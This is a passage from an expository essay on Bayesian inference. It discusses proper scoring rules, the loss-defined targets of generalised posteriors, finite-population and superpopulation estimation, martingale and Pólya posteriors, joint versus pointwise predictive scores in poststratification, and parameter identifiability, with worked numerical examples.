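and lower is better. A constant factor in $q$ only adds a constant to $\log q$, and differentiation removes it. For a normal forecast $N(\mu,\sigma^2)$, the score is $(x-\mu)^2/\sigma^4-2/\sigma^2$. It is local in a looser sense than Bernardo's, because it uses the slope and curvature of the log density at the outcome.

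Suppose the analysts' 100 normal measurements have a sample mean of exactly 1. Under the log score, the analyst with the prior $N(0,1)$ beats the fixed value $\theta=0$ by 47.2 nats, and the analyst with $N(0,100^2)$ beats it by 43.1. If we apply the Hyvärinen score to the joint forecast of all the measurements, the leads are 98.01 and 98.00, and a flat prior also gives 98.00. The two scores have different units, so we can't compare the sizes of their leads, but the width of the prior hardly affects the lead under the Hyvärinen score.

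Dawid and Musio themselves point out that, if the true mean is zero, this joint version wrongly selects the model with an unknown mean whenever the sample mean is more than 1.41 standard errors from zero. That happens 16% of the time at any sample size, the same error rate as leave-one-out had with the fair coin. They therefore recommend adding up the Hyvärinen scores of the one-step forecasts when consistency matters. With a noise variance of 1, this adds a penalty of roughly $\log n$ per parameter, and the method then typically selects the simplest true model in large samples.

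However, the one-step total again depends on the order of the measurements. With a flat prior and measurements of 0, 0 and 3, the second and third forecasts have a total score of 1.67. If the measurements arrive as 0, 3 and 0, the total is 0.92.

*A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"* (2015) objects that the choice of the Hyvärinen score is arbitrary. It adds that the score doesn't work for discrete data or for the Laplace distribution, whose density has a sharp corner at its peak. Dawid and Musio reply that many homogeneous scores would work, including some for discrete data. *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio* (2015) argues that model comparison loses its Bayesian coherence without the likelihood, which is a deeper problem for estimation. A difference in Hyvärinen scores is not a change in log odds, so we can't combine it with prior probabilities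 to find how probable each model is.

### Changing the loss changes the parameter

Dawid and Musio change the score but still learn by Bayes' rule. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) change the learning rule. They argued that a coherent update for a general loss must have the exponential form that Fong and Holmes use. The posterior then describes beliefs about

$$\theta_0=\arg\min_\theta\int l(\theta,y)\,g_0(y)\,dy,$$

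the value of $\theta$ with the smallest expected loss under the true distribution of the data, $g_0$. No value of $\theta$ has to give that distribution exactly.

The loss therefore defines what we are estimating. Suppose waiting times $y$ follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and we want a single number $\theta$ to describe them. The target is the mean, 1, if the loss is $(y-\theta)^2$, and the median, about 0.69, if it is $|y-\theta|$. With enough data, two analysts who use these losses will become certain of different values of $\theta$, each correct for its own loss.

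An ordinary likelihood involves the same choice. If we model the waiting times as $N(\theta,1)$, the log loss is half the squared error plus a constant, so Bayes' rule targets the mean. If we keep this model but use the CRPS as the loss, the target moves to 0.88. These losses would all target the same $\theta$ if the data came from $N(\theta,1)$, because any strictly proper score has its best expected value at the true distribution. Switching between such scores therefore changes the target only if the model is wrong.

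The weight $w$ doesn't affect the target, but it affects how certain we become. With squared error and a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation after $n$ observations is $1/\sqrt{2wn}$, so quadrupling $w$ halves it. Bayes' rule sets $w=1$ for the log loss, but for other losses we have to justify the value of $w$ separately. Jacob and colleagues describe weighting data sets differently when an analyst trusts one part of a model less than another.

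Fong and Holmes recommend that anyone who prefers another loss use it both to update beliefs and to score models, so that learning and evaluation follow the same criterion. For the median waiting time, this means scoring each observation by the logarithm of the posterior average of $\exp(-w|y-\theta|)$. The sum of these scores doesn't depend on the order of the data, but it is generally not the log probability of the data under any model, since $\exp(-w|y-\theta|)$ integrates to one over $y$ only when $w=2$.

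## What is being estimated when the population is finite?

The loss function determines what we estimate when the model is wrong, but the target can be unclear even when the model is right. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults and we measure the heights of 100 of them, chosen at random. "The average height" could mean the average for the 10,000 actual people, or the average for the process that produced them, which could by chance have produced slightly different people. Statisticians call the imagined infinite source of such people a *superpopulation*, and its mean is an ordinary parameter.

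We could find the average height of the actual 10,000 people by measuring them all. We have measured only 100 of them, so to infer the average we have to predict the heights of the other 9,900. This makes it a prediction problem, although nearly everyone would call it estimation.

### Three unknowns in one town

Suppose the heights are independent draws from $N(\theta,\sigma^2)$ with known $\sigma$, and $\theta$ has a flat prior. After we measure $n$ people whose mean height is $\bar y$, the posterior for the superpopulation mean $\theta$ is $N(\bar y,\sigma^2/n)$.

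The next person's height is $\theta$ plus a personal deviation with variance $\sigma^2$. The two sources of uncertainty are independent, so the variance of our forecast is $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$.

The mean of the whole town, $\bar Y$, is a weighted average of the mean we measured and the mean of the $N-n$ people we didn't measure. The unmeasured mean is $\theta$ plus an average of $N-n$ deviations, so its variance is $\sigma^2/n+\sigma^2/(N-n)$. It has weight $(N-n)/N$ in the town's mean, which gives

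$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y\mid y)=\Big(\frac{N-n}{N}\Big)^2\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N-n}\Big)=\Big(1-\frac nN\Big)\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Survey statisticians get the same expression without a prior, by considering all the samples they might have drawn. They call the factor $1-n/N$ the *finite population correction*. The table gives the posterior standard deviations in centimetres for $N=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=10$.

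| People measured | Superpopulation mean | Mean of the 10,000 | One new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 10.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.141 | 0.100 | 10.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0 | 10.00 |

With 100 people measured, the town's mean and the superpopulation mean are almost equally uncertain, so the distinction between them is easy to overlook. A full census removes all error in the estimate of the town's mean but leaves an error of 0.1 cm in the estimate of the superpopulation mean, because the 10,000 residents are a sample from the superpopulation. After a census, every resident has been measured, so the "new person" has to be someone who moves in.

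The right target depends on the question. A supplier ordering uniforms for the town needs to know about the actual residents, and a census would remove the uncertainty. A biologist asking how childhood diet affects height wants to know about the process that determines height, and would still be uncertain about it after measuring every resident.

### From one person to infinitely many

The next person and the superpopulation mean are the two ends of a scale. If we forecast the average height of the next $k$ people, the variance is

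$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1n+\frac1k\Big).$$

The first term comes from not knowing $\theta$, and the second from the people's own deviations, which average out as $k$ grows.

| People averaged, $k$ | Standard deviation (cm) | Share of variance from not knowing $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.05 | 1% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.41 | 50% |
| 9,900 | 1.005 | 99% |
| Infinitely many | 1.000 | 100% |

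No natural point on this scale separates prediction from estimation. Knowing $\theta$ would remove almost none of the uncertainty when $k=1$ and almost all of it when $k=9{,}900$.

As $k$ grows, the average of the $k$ people approaches $\theta$, so the log score of our forecast approaches the log posterior density at the true $\theta$. That is the score we would give the posterior if we could observe the parameter. Recall the three analysts who measured a quantity 100 times. When they forecast a single further measurement, the analyst with the prior $N(0,1)$ had an expected lead of only 0.0075 nats over the one with the narrow prior $N(0.7,0.1^2)$. If they forecast the average of a very large number of further measurements, the expected lead would be 1.66 nats.

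The benefit of averaging over the posterior also grows with $k$. If we plug in the sample mean as though it were the truth, our expected regret on the average of $k$ people is $k/(2n)$ nats. With the posterior predictive, it is $\frac12\ln(1+k/n)$ nats. When $n=100$, the two are almost equal for one person, but for the average of 9,900 people they are 49.5 and 2.3 nats.

### Parameters as facts about unseen data

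If an average over enough people is as good as a parameter, perhaps we can define parameters that way, as Bernardo did. Bruno de Finetti had already done so in 1937. A sequence is *exchangeable* for someone if their probability for a series of outcomes doesn't depend on the order. De Finetti proved that if we regard an endless sequence of coin tosses as exchangeable, our probability for any particular $n$ tosses with $h$ heads must have the form

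$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\int_0^1\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\Pi(\theta).$$

This is the prior predictive of a coin with unknown bias, although we didn't assume a bias. In the theorem, $\theta$ is the share of heads in the infinite sequence, and the prior $\Pi$ is our forecast of that share. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, report that de Finetti considered parameters "metaphysical" and wanted probability statements only about things people can observe.

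De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence. Suppose we draw both balls from a bag that holds one red ball and one black. The two possible orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable, but they never match. Tosses of a coin with unknown bias $\theta$ can't behave this way, because two tosses match with probability $\theta^2+(1-\theta)^2$, which is at least one half. A similar theorem for finite sequences uses draws without replacement from an urn of unknown contents instead of coin tosses. Rougier (2015) proves this version in *Exchangeability, the ‘Histogram Theorem’* and applies exchangeability to predicting a member of a population who is not in the sample. When the population is finite, then, the unknown is the list of actual values, which we can understand without a superpopulation.

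Joseph Doob showed in 1949 how to recover a posterior from forecasts. Suppose we draw an imaginary next observation from the posterior predictive, update on it, draw another, and so on. The posterior mean is then a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value, and it converges to a limit. If we repeat this process from the start many times, the limits are distributed exactly like the posterior for $\theta$.

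Fong and colleagues demonstrate this with ten observations from $N(2,1)$ and the prior $N(0,1)$, which give a posterior mean of 1.84. They repeatedly simulated 1,000 further observations and recorded the final posterior mean each time. The distribution of these means closely matched the usual posterior, as expected, because its exact standard deviation is 0.300 after 1,000 simulated observations and 0.302 after infinitely many.

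They then drop the prior and likelihood. The analyst chooses a rule for forecasting the next observation from the data so far, and uses it to fill in the rest of the population. The parameter is whatever the analyst would compute from the completed data, such as its mean, its median or the value with the smallest total loss. Its distribution over many completions is the *martingale posterior*. The expected forecast after one more imaginary observation must equal the present forecast. For a population of size $N$, the analyst keeps the $n$ observed values and fills in only the other $N-n$, and the resulting distribution describes the uncertainty about the actual population.

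This construction shows how little we can learn about a parameter from a score on the next observation. Suppose that, after seven heads in ten tosses, one person forecasts heads with probability 0.7 on every future toss, whatever happens. Another puts seven balls marked "heads" and three marked "tails" in an urn, and after each draw returns the ball with a copy of itself. Both give heads a probability of 0.7 on the next toss, so they get the same score. In both cases, the expected value of every later forecast is also 0.7. But the first person is certain that the long-run share of heads is 0.7, while the urn gives that share a Beta(7, 3) distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The two people differ only in how they would learn from later tosses, and we can test that difference only by forecasting several tosses jointly.

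By giving up the prior, Fong and colleagues lose the usual guarantee of coherent updating, and their forecasts need not be exchangeable, so the order of the data can affect the answer. They accept these drawbacks and argue that choosing a forecasting rule is no more subjective than choosing a likelihood, and that it spares the analyst from stating beliefs about quantities with no physical meaning. According to *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026), researchers have since extended the method to quantile regression, time series and mixture models.

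### Filling in the rest of a population

Fong and colleagues trace survey statisticians' practice of predicting a population's unsampled values to Roberts in 1965 and to Ericson's *Subjective Bayesian Models in Sampling Finite Populations* (1969). Ericson treated the $N$ values in the population as the unknowns and gave them an exchangeable prior, so observing the sample updates beliefs about the rest of the population. The calculation for the town is a simple case of this approach.

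The *Pólya posterior* of Ghosh and Meeden makes do without the normal model. We put the 100 measured heights in an urn, draw one, and return it with a copy, until we have added 9,900 heights. This gives one complete imaginary town, and we repeat the procedure to get thousands. If $s^2$ is the sample variance, the variance of the town's mean across these copies is

$$\Big(1-\frac nN\Big)\frac{s^2}{n}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

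If the sample standard deviation is 10 cm, the posterior standard deviation is 0.985 cm, compared with 0.995 cm under the normal model. The same imaginary towns also give a posterior for the median, or for the share of people taller than 180 cm. As the population grows without limit, the procedure becomes the Bayesian bootstrap, which Rubin introduced in 1981.

Rao (2011), in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*, summarises the assumption behind the urn as "unseen are like the seen". He notes that the Pólya posterior is called a pseudo-posterior because it doesn't come from any single prior, but that it performs reasonably well under simple random sampling. He is less sure about samples of clusters, such as villages or schools, when the clusters differ in size. *Discussion of "Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice"* (2011)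 defends the approach on the ground that prior knowledge about a finite population can seldom be expressed as a prior distribution. It adds that many standard survey estimators can be proved *admissible* using Ghosh and Meeden's theory, which means that no other estimator is at least as good for every possible population and better for some.

The urn's assumption fails badly for some questions. An imaginary town contains only heights that we measured, so the Pólya posterior assigns probability 1 to the tallest person in town being in our sample, although the actual probability is 1%.

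It also fails if the sample is unrepresentative. In *Finite Population Survey Sampling*, Banerjee (2023) discusses models for populations whose members depend on each other in complicated ways, and for cases where the chance of a response depends on the answer. Robins and Ritov have a well-known example of a different difficulty, which arises when sampling probabilities are known but unequal.

### Existing groups and new groups

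The same distinction applies to groups. Suppose we compare several treatments, schools or states, and want to know how much their effects vary. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, distinguishes two standard deviations. The finite-population standard deviation, $s$, measures the spread of the effects of the groups we have. The superpopulation standard deviation, $\sigma$, measures the spread of the distribution from which we imagine those effects came, and we use it to predict the effect of a new group.

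Even perfect knowledge of the existing groups can leave $\sigma$ very uncertain. Suppose we know the effects of five treatments exactly, and their standard deviation $s$ is 10. With a standard vague prior, the 95% posterior interval for $\sigma$ still runs from 6.0 to 28.7. With 50 treatments, it would run from 8.4 to 12.5.

Gelman uses the distinction to explain an old and confusing one between *fixed effects* and *random effects*. In his account, analysts who call effects fixed want to know about the existing groups, and those who call them random want to know about new ones. Analysts can use the same hierarchical model for both questions. He emphasises $s$ in his summaries.

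Zaslavsky objected in *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"* that researchers seldom want a finite-population variance. Economists who analyse the 50 American states, for example, usually want a more general law, so they treat the states as part of a larger hypothetical population, even though no other states exist. Gelman, in *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"*, agreed that $\sigma$ is the relevant summary for predictions about new groups. He had emphasised $s$ partly for continuity with classical methods, and noted that $\sigma$ is inherently hard to estimate from as few as five treatments.

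This reverses the usual association of parameters with estimation. The parameter $\sigma$ matters mainly for predicting a new group, and describing the existing groups requires it only as a step in the calculation.

### Why pointwise scores mislead about totals

Even if learning a population's mean is a prediction problem, the usual pointwise predictive scores don't suit it, because they don't measure how errors combine.

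In the town, our forecast for each unmeasured person has a standard deviation of 10.05 cm. If we treated the 9,900 forecasts as independent, their mean would have a standard deviation of $10.05/\sqrt{9900}$, or about 0.10 cm. The standard deviation of the town's mean would also be about 0.10 cm, when the correct figure is 0.995 cm. A 95% interval based on the wrong figure would contain the town's true mean only about 16% of the time.

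The forecasts aren't independent because they share the error in our estimate of $\theta$. If the 100 people we measured happened to be 1 cm too tall on average, we would overestimate the others by 1 cm on average. The correlation between any two forecasts is 1/101. That is negligible for two people, but over 9,900 people it makes the standard deviation of the mean ten times larger than if the forecasts were independent.

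A pointwise score can't reveal the mistake, because the correct forecast and the independent one assign the same distribution to each person's height and so score the same whatever the heights turn out to be. If we measured all 9,900 people and scored the forecasts jointly, the correct one would score 47 nats better on average.

However, we can't run that test with the sample alone. If we fit the model to 90 of the 100 people and jointly score the forecast of the other ten, the correct forecast's expected advantage is only 0.003 nats. We can't detect the dependence in this example with any score on the sample, so we have to get it from the model by averaging over the posterior.

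When observations are strongly dependent, joint scoring is useful even within a sample. In *Joint leave-group-out cross-validation in Bayesian spatial models*, Cooper, Vehtari and Forbes (2025) simulated data on a square grid of 576 points, held out square blocks, and scored each block both jointly and pointwise. The joint scores varied less between simulated data sets, so they led to the better model more reliably, particularly when neighbouring points were strongly correlated and the models were hard to tell apart. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) reports the same pattern for time series. The two kinds of score performed about equally well on independent data. As the dependence approached its maximum, the pointwise score led to the wrong model much more often, while the joint score's error rate barely changed.

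### Checking estimates from unrepresentative samples

The difference between individuals and totals matters for opinion polls, whose samples rarely resemble the population. *Multilevel regression and poststratification* (MRP) is a popular way to correct for this mismatch. The analyst divides the population into cells by traits such as age, sex and education, and uses a hierarchical model to estimate the share of people in each cell who would answer yes. The population estimate is the average of these shares, weighted by each cell's census count. Its quality depends on the model, so analysts want to compare models, and leave-one-out cross-validation is a convenient way to do so.

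In *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) …*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) tested whether LOO works for MRP. They simulated 100 populations of 10,000 people and drew an unrepresentative sample of 1,000 from each. Every person had four traits. One strongly affected both the person's answer and their chance of being sampled, a second strongly affected only the answer, a third strongly affected only the chance of being sampled, and the fourth had no strong effect on either.

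| | Weak effect on being sampled | Strong effect on being sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Weak effect on the answer | $X_1$ | $X_3$ |
| Strong effect on the answer | $X_2$ | $X_4$ |

Leaving out $X_4$ should bias the estimate for the population, while leaving out $X_2$ should only make it less precise. Kuh and colleagues fitted 15 models, one for each combination of traits, and compared each model's leave-one-out log score with the quality of its intervals, judged against the known truth. Their interval measure is lower for better models, so perfect agreement would give a correlation of −1.

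The correlation was −0.98 for predictions of individuals in the sample, but only −0.53 for the population mean. Reweighting the score to make the sample resemble the population improved the second correlation to −0.69. Both the unweighted and reweighted scores identified the best models, which included $X_2$ and $X_4$. But the unweighted score was slightly better for models with $X_2$ alone than for models with $X_4$ alone, even though the latter estimated the population mean almost as well as the best models.

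A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose half the people in a town own a car and, independently, half are retired. Car owners are much more likely to support a new road:

| | Retired | Not retired |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a car | 95% | 65% |
| No car | 35% | 5% |

Support in the town is 50%. Our sample has the right share of car owners, but 80% of it is retired. With a large sample, a model that uses only car ownership will estimate support at 89% among owners and 29% among the rest, and its estimate for the town will be 59%. A model that uses only retirement will estimate 65% among retired people and 35% among the rest, and its estimate for the town will be exactly right. But the car model has the better log score on people in the sample, −0.47 nats per person against −0.65. Reweighting the scores to match the town doesn't change the ranking, because the car model still scores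 better, at −0.53, on people drawn evenly from the whole town.

The retirement model makes larger errors about individuals than the car model, but they cancel in the total, while the car model's errors mostly have the same sign. Kuh and colleagues suspect that this kind of cancellation explains their results. In a further simulation, they strengthened the effect of $X_2$ on the answer, and the score ranked the models with $X_2$ alone second, after the models with both traits. When they strengthened the effect of $X_4$ instead, the models with $X_4$ alone came second. The best models for the population mean were the same both times.

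They also found that the best model depended on the subgroup being estimated. For people with a particular value of $X_2$, models without $X_2$ did much worse, though they had done well for the whole population. A good model for the nation may therefore be a poor one for a particular age group, and the leave-one-out scores were little help in choosing a model for each group.

Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman (2024), in *Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction*, changed the score to fit the goal. If $\hat p_j$ and $p_j$ are the estimated and true shares in cell $j$, and $N_j$ is the number of people in it, the squared error of the population estimate is

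$$\left(\frac{\sum_j N_j(\hat p_j-p_j)}{\sum_j N_j}\right)^2.$$

Errors in opposite directions can cancel here, unlike in the usual approach, which squares each cell's error before adding. Kennedy and colleagues modified the continuous ranked probability score in the same way. To estimate the scores without knowing the truth, they left out one cell at a time, predicted its share from the others, and compared the prediction with the share observed in the sample.

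Kennedy and colleagues tested this on populations of 20,000 with samples of 1,000, using four of the earlier models. The new scores ranked the models correctly, both for the population and for subgroups, but made every model look considerably more accurate than it was. Leaving out cells barely reduced this problem. They therefore recommend the scores only for ranking models. They call their simulation severe, so the method still needs testing in more ordinary conditions.

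They leave the cause of the underestimate open, but the height example suggests one. Suppose we estimate the town's mean height by the sample mean, then leave out each of the 100 people in turn and predict the missing height from the mean of the other 99. The 100 errors always add up to zero, so if we judged our estimate by this total, it would look perfect even if the people sampled were much taller than the town's average. Any way of dividing the sample compares it only with itself, so it can't fully show how far the whole sample is from the population.

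*Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators* (Dong and Li, 2026) proves a version of this for surveys that estimate a separate figure for each district or province. Dong and Li divide the households in every sampled neighbourhood among five groups, fit the models to four, and compare the estimates for each area with simple weighted averages from the fifth. The resulting bias in the comparison of two models cannot be estimated from one survey, but they can put an upper limit on it. If the gap between the models is smaller than that limit, they call the result inconclusive.

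They applied the method to women's literacy in Zambia, using a 2024 survey designed to cover 13,625 households. It led them to reject a model that pulled every province's estimate too strongly towards the national average, but it didn't show which of two standard models was better overall.

A common alternative is to leave out a whole area and predict it from the others. In 50 simulated surveys, this method chose the model with too much smoothing every time. It tests how well a model predicts a new area, but the survey is meant to estimate areas that supplied data. A model that mostly ignores an area's own data predicts almost as well without them, so the test favours it.

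Estimates for groups can also be much better than the individual predictions behind them. *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates* (2026) uses MRP to estimate how far people travel. For municipalities left out of the fitting, predictions for individual cells were typically wrong by a factor of about two. In a check on five such municipalities, 94% intervals contained 91% of the observed cell values and all the municipal averages. Five municipalities are too few to show that the intervals for averages have the intended coverage, since intervals that are too wide would also contain all the averages.

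### Is all inference prediction?

If a parameter only summarizes data we haven't seen, we might drop the distinction between estimation and prediction. Seymour Geisser, who helped establish cross-validation, called parameters "artificial constructs" in 1975 and thought predicting observables much more important. Leo Egidi, in *Prediction isn’t everything, but everything is prediction*, makes the broader claim, developed with Jonah Gabry, that every goal of statistical inference can be restated as prediction. Like Billheimer in 2019, they would focus on observable events, and would teach students that the posterior for $\theta$ is an intermediate step towards the posterior predictive.

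Clarke and Yao similarly put prediction first. They consider the objection that we can validate a model by testing its fit, without forecasting anything. They answer that once we admit the model is false, so many other models usually fit acceptably that their predictions vary too widely to be useful. In their view, only successful predictions can show that a model deserves trust.

Readers of Egidi's post offered counterexamples. A biologist dilutes a solution of bacteria ten thousandfold, counts the colonies that grow from it, and wants to know how many bacteria there were at the start. A physicist drops balls in a vacuum to measure the strength of gravity. Both want the parameter, and it seems contrived to say that they are forecasting future colonies or falls. Another reader replied that the biologist could have counted the original bacteria another way, so their number is also an observable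 to predict. This reply works, but only if "prediction" covers any unknown fact, including facts about the past.

Replying in the same discussion, Gelman accepts much of the claim. He attributes to Donald Rubin the view that all inference concerns missing data. In a survey the missing data are the answers of people outside the sample, in an experiment they are the results each person would have had under the treatment they didn't receive, and in Bayesian inference they include the parameters. But he adds that parameters are useful even to someone who only wants predictions, because they can generalise to new settings in a way that pure prediction cannot. He gives poststratification as a related case.

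The road example shows what he means. Someone who only forecasts the next person in the sample should say 59%, and will be right on average as long as the sampling continues in the same way. But that figure is wrong for the town. To estimate support in the town, we need to know that support is 65% among retired people and 35% among others, and to assume that these figures hold outside the sample. They are parameters, and they are useful because they stay the same when the mix of people changes.

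A committed predictivist can answer that the town's residents are observable too, so we should have forecast them directly. That is fair, but forecasting people unlike those in the sample requires an assumption about what the two groups have in common, and parameters exist largely to state such assumptions. The strength of gravity likewise connects phenomena as different as falling balls, pendulums and the orbits of satellites. These are not repeats of one another, so exchangeability alone could not justify learning about one from another.

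De Finetti's and Doob's theorems show that, for exchangeable data, a belief about a parameter is equivalent to a joint forecast of an endless series of future observations. The usual posterior predictive score, however, rates forecasts one observation at a time. Someone who accepts that all inference is prediction must still decide which unseen data to predict, and whether to score them individually or jointly.

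## What can the scores show when a parameter is hard to identify?

Even a joint forecast of infinitely many observations determines a belief about a parameter only if the parameter affects those observations. A parameter is *identified* if its different values imply different distributions of data, so that enough data can determine it. Many useful models have parameters that are not identified, and a perfect forecast of the data can leave their values unknown.

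### A sum of two unknowns

Suppose a parcel weighs $a$ grams more than its label states, and a scale adds a constant error of $b$ grams. Each weighing also has independent noise with variance 1, so the scale's reading minus the label weight, $x$, comes from $N(a+b,1)$. If $a$ were 1 gram higher and $b$ 1 gram lower, the data would have the same distribution, so only the sum $a+b$ is identified.

Two analysts treat $a$ and $b$ as independent and normal with mean zero. The cautious analyst gives each a variance of 1. The trusting analyst has more faith in the scale, and gives $a$ a variance of 1.9 and $b$ a variance of 0.1. Both therefore believe that $a+b$ follows $N(0,2)$. They make the same forecasts before seeing any data and after any amount of it, so they tie on the marginal likelihood, leave-one-out cross-validation, and any other scoring rule, joint or pointwise.

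Their beliefs about $a$ are different. If the prior variances are $v_a$ and $v_b$, the posterior variance of $a$ after $n$ weighings is

$$v_a-\frac{v_a^2}{v_a+v_b+1/n},$$

which tends to $v_av_b/(v_a+v_b)$ as $n$ grows.

| Weighings | Variance of $a$, cautious analyst | Variance of $a$, trusting analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.697 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.181 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.104 |
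| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.095 |

Suppose we learn from unlimited data that $a+b=2$. The cautious analyst's 95% interval for $a$ runs from −0.39 to 2.39, and the trusting analyst's from 1.30 to 2.50. If $a=b=1$, the trusting analyst's interval excludes the true value, and their log density at $a=1$ is 2.50 nats lower than it was before the data. If $a=2$ and $b=0$, the trusting analyst's estimate is much better than the cautious analyst's. We can't tell from the weighings which case is true.

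The identity between regret and the growth of the posterior still holds here, but only for $a$ and $b$ jointly. Data never change either analyst's belief about how a given sum divides into $a$ and $b$, so the regret measures only what they learn about the sum. If $a=b=1$, the trusting analyst's joint log prior density at the truth is 3.43 nats below the cautious analyst's, and the gap between their log posterior densities there stays at 3.43 nats however much data they collect. The marginal likelihood showed this kind of gap between priors when the three analysts measured a single mean, but it doesn't show it here. The claim that the log score of the prior predictive suits estimation therefore applies only to differences between priors that affect the forecasts.

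To learn $a$, we need another kind of evidence, such as weighings on a scale that we know has no constant error. With the sum already known to be 2, the cautious analyst's forecast for such a weighing is $N(1,1.5)$ and the trusting analyst's is $N(1.9,1.095)$. Because these forecasts differ, the log score can distinguish between the analysts. If $a=1$, ten of these weighings favour the cautious analyst by an average of 1.69 nats.

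Whole models can also be hard to identify. Suppose a die lands on six a fifth of the time. One model attributes this to a weight hidden under the opposite face, and another to the die's shape, which was shaved so that it isn't quite a cube. If both models give the same probabilities to every sequence of rolls, no number of rolls can separate them, though measuring the die with calipers might. The fair hundred-sided die was an easier case because the model with equal faces forecast the early rolls better. But those better forecasts were evidence about the die's shape only for someone who already had reason to connect symmetry with equal probabilities.

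### Lindley's remark and the replies

In 1971 Lindley remarked that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". *Bayesian identifiability* (San Martín and González, 2010) quotes this as a striking example of the confusion around the subject. Lindley was right in the sense that both analysts can compute and report a posterior for $a$, while a frequentist has no consistent estimate of it.

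That posterior requires a proper prior. *Problematic Posteriors*, in Stan's user guide, fits 100 simulated data points with a model whose two intercepts enter only through their sum. With flat priors, the posterior is improper because its density is constant along an infinite ridge. Putting normal priors on the two intercepts makes the posterior proper, and so does replacing the two intercepts with a single one.

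Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agreed that a proper prior always makes the analysis possible, but added that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because some quantity has exactly the same distribution before and after the data. That quantity is $a-b$ for the cautious analyst and $a-19b$ for the trusting analyst, whose prior makes $a-19b$ independent of the sum. Gelman's *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) has a simpler example, a probability whose prior and posterior are both Beta(2, 2). The posterior is proper, but Gelman would still call the parameter unidentified.

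Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, explains how the posterior of an unidentified parameter can move at all. Rewrite the parameters as an identified part $\phi_I$, which alone determines the distribution of the data, and a remainder $\phi_N$. Then

$$p(\phi_N\mid\phi_I,\text{data})=p(\phi_N\mid\phi_I).$$

We learn about $\phi_I$ from the data, then learn about $\phi_N$ through our prior beliefs about how the two are related. Gustafson calls this *indirect learning*. With unlimited data, the posterior for $\phi_N$ becomes its prior conditional on the true $\phi_I$, which gives the limits of 0.5 and 0.095.

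San Martín and González don't accept that this is learning about the unidentified parameter. They use the example of a medical test with no perfect test to check it against. If the share of people with the disease is $\omega$, the test detects a fraction $\alpha$ of them, and it correctly clears a fraction $\beta$ of everyone else, then the share of positive results is

$$p=\alpha\omega+(1-\beta)(1-\omega).$$

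Results from this test can determine $p$ but not the three quantities it depends on. For example, 26% of results will be positive if 20% of people are ill and the test is right 90% of the time for both groups, or if 10% are ill and the test is right 80% of the time. A health service forecasting next week's positive results doesn't need to know which of these cases is true, but one ordering treatments does. San Martín and González want anyone who reports a posterior for $\omega$ to warn readers that the data have informed only $p$.

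This warning is sensible, but it understates how much we can learn from the data. If we assume that the test is better than guessing, $p$ must lie between $1-\beta$ and $\alpha$. A positive rate of 26% therefore implies that the test correctly clears at least 74% of healthy people, whatever prior we put on the possible values. Statisticians call a parameter *partially identified* when the data can only confine it to a range. In *Bayesian inference in partially identified models*, Gustafson asks how much a Bayesian's distribution over the range adds to the range itself. In the parcel example, the data don't restrict $a$ at all, so its interval comes entirely from the prior.

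A prior can also identify a parameter by ruling values out. If $x$ comes from $N(|a|,1)$, the data can't determine the sign of $a$, but a prior that allows only positive values does. San Martín and González call such restrictions dogmatic. A prior that favours positive values, however strongly, without ruling out negative ones leaves $a$ unidentified. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, are more favourable to priors and give cases where a prior identifies a parameter without fixing its value.

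### When information arrives slowly

A parameter can be identified in theory and still be very hard to learn. Suppose the scale has another setting that reduces its constant error by a tenth, so that weighings there come from $N(a+0.9b,1)$. The averages at the two settings now differ by $0.1b$ on average, so enough data will determine both unknowns, but such a small difference is hard to detect in the noise.

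The table assumes that $a=b=1$. Its last column gives the cautious analyst's average lead in log marginal likelihood.

| Weighings at each setting | Standard deviation of $a$, cautious | Standard deviation of $a$, trusting | Cautious analyst's lead (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 2.83 |
| 100,000 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 3.36 |

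After 100 weighings at each setting, both analysts know $a+b$ to within about 0.08 grams, but they still disagree about $a$ almost as much as if it were unidentified. The marginal likelihood eventually reflects the whole 3.43-nat difference between their priors, but only after tens of thousands of weighings. Between 100 and 1,000 weighings at each setting, one analyst's lead in marginal likelihood grows by about 0.0005 nats per weighing. A difference that small would be hard to detect in a pointwise score on the next weighing, even though the analysts' estimates of $a$ are still far apart.

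Gustafson found that estimates can be worse when a model is weakly identified than when it is not identified at all. He considered two imperfect tests for exposure to something harmful. The model has five unknowns, which are the two error rates of each test and the share of people exposed, but the data determine only three numbers. Dividing the population into two groups gives six unknowns and six numbers, and the model is then identified unless both groups have the same rate of exposure. Estimation is also difficult when the two rates are close. When the overall rate was 30% and the groups differed by 10 percentage points, the typical error in the estimated overall rate was about 12 points according to large-sample theory, even with 2,000 people.

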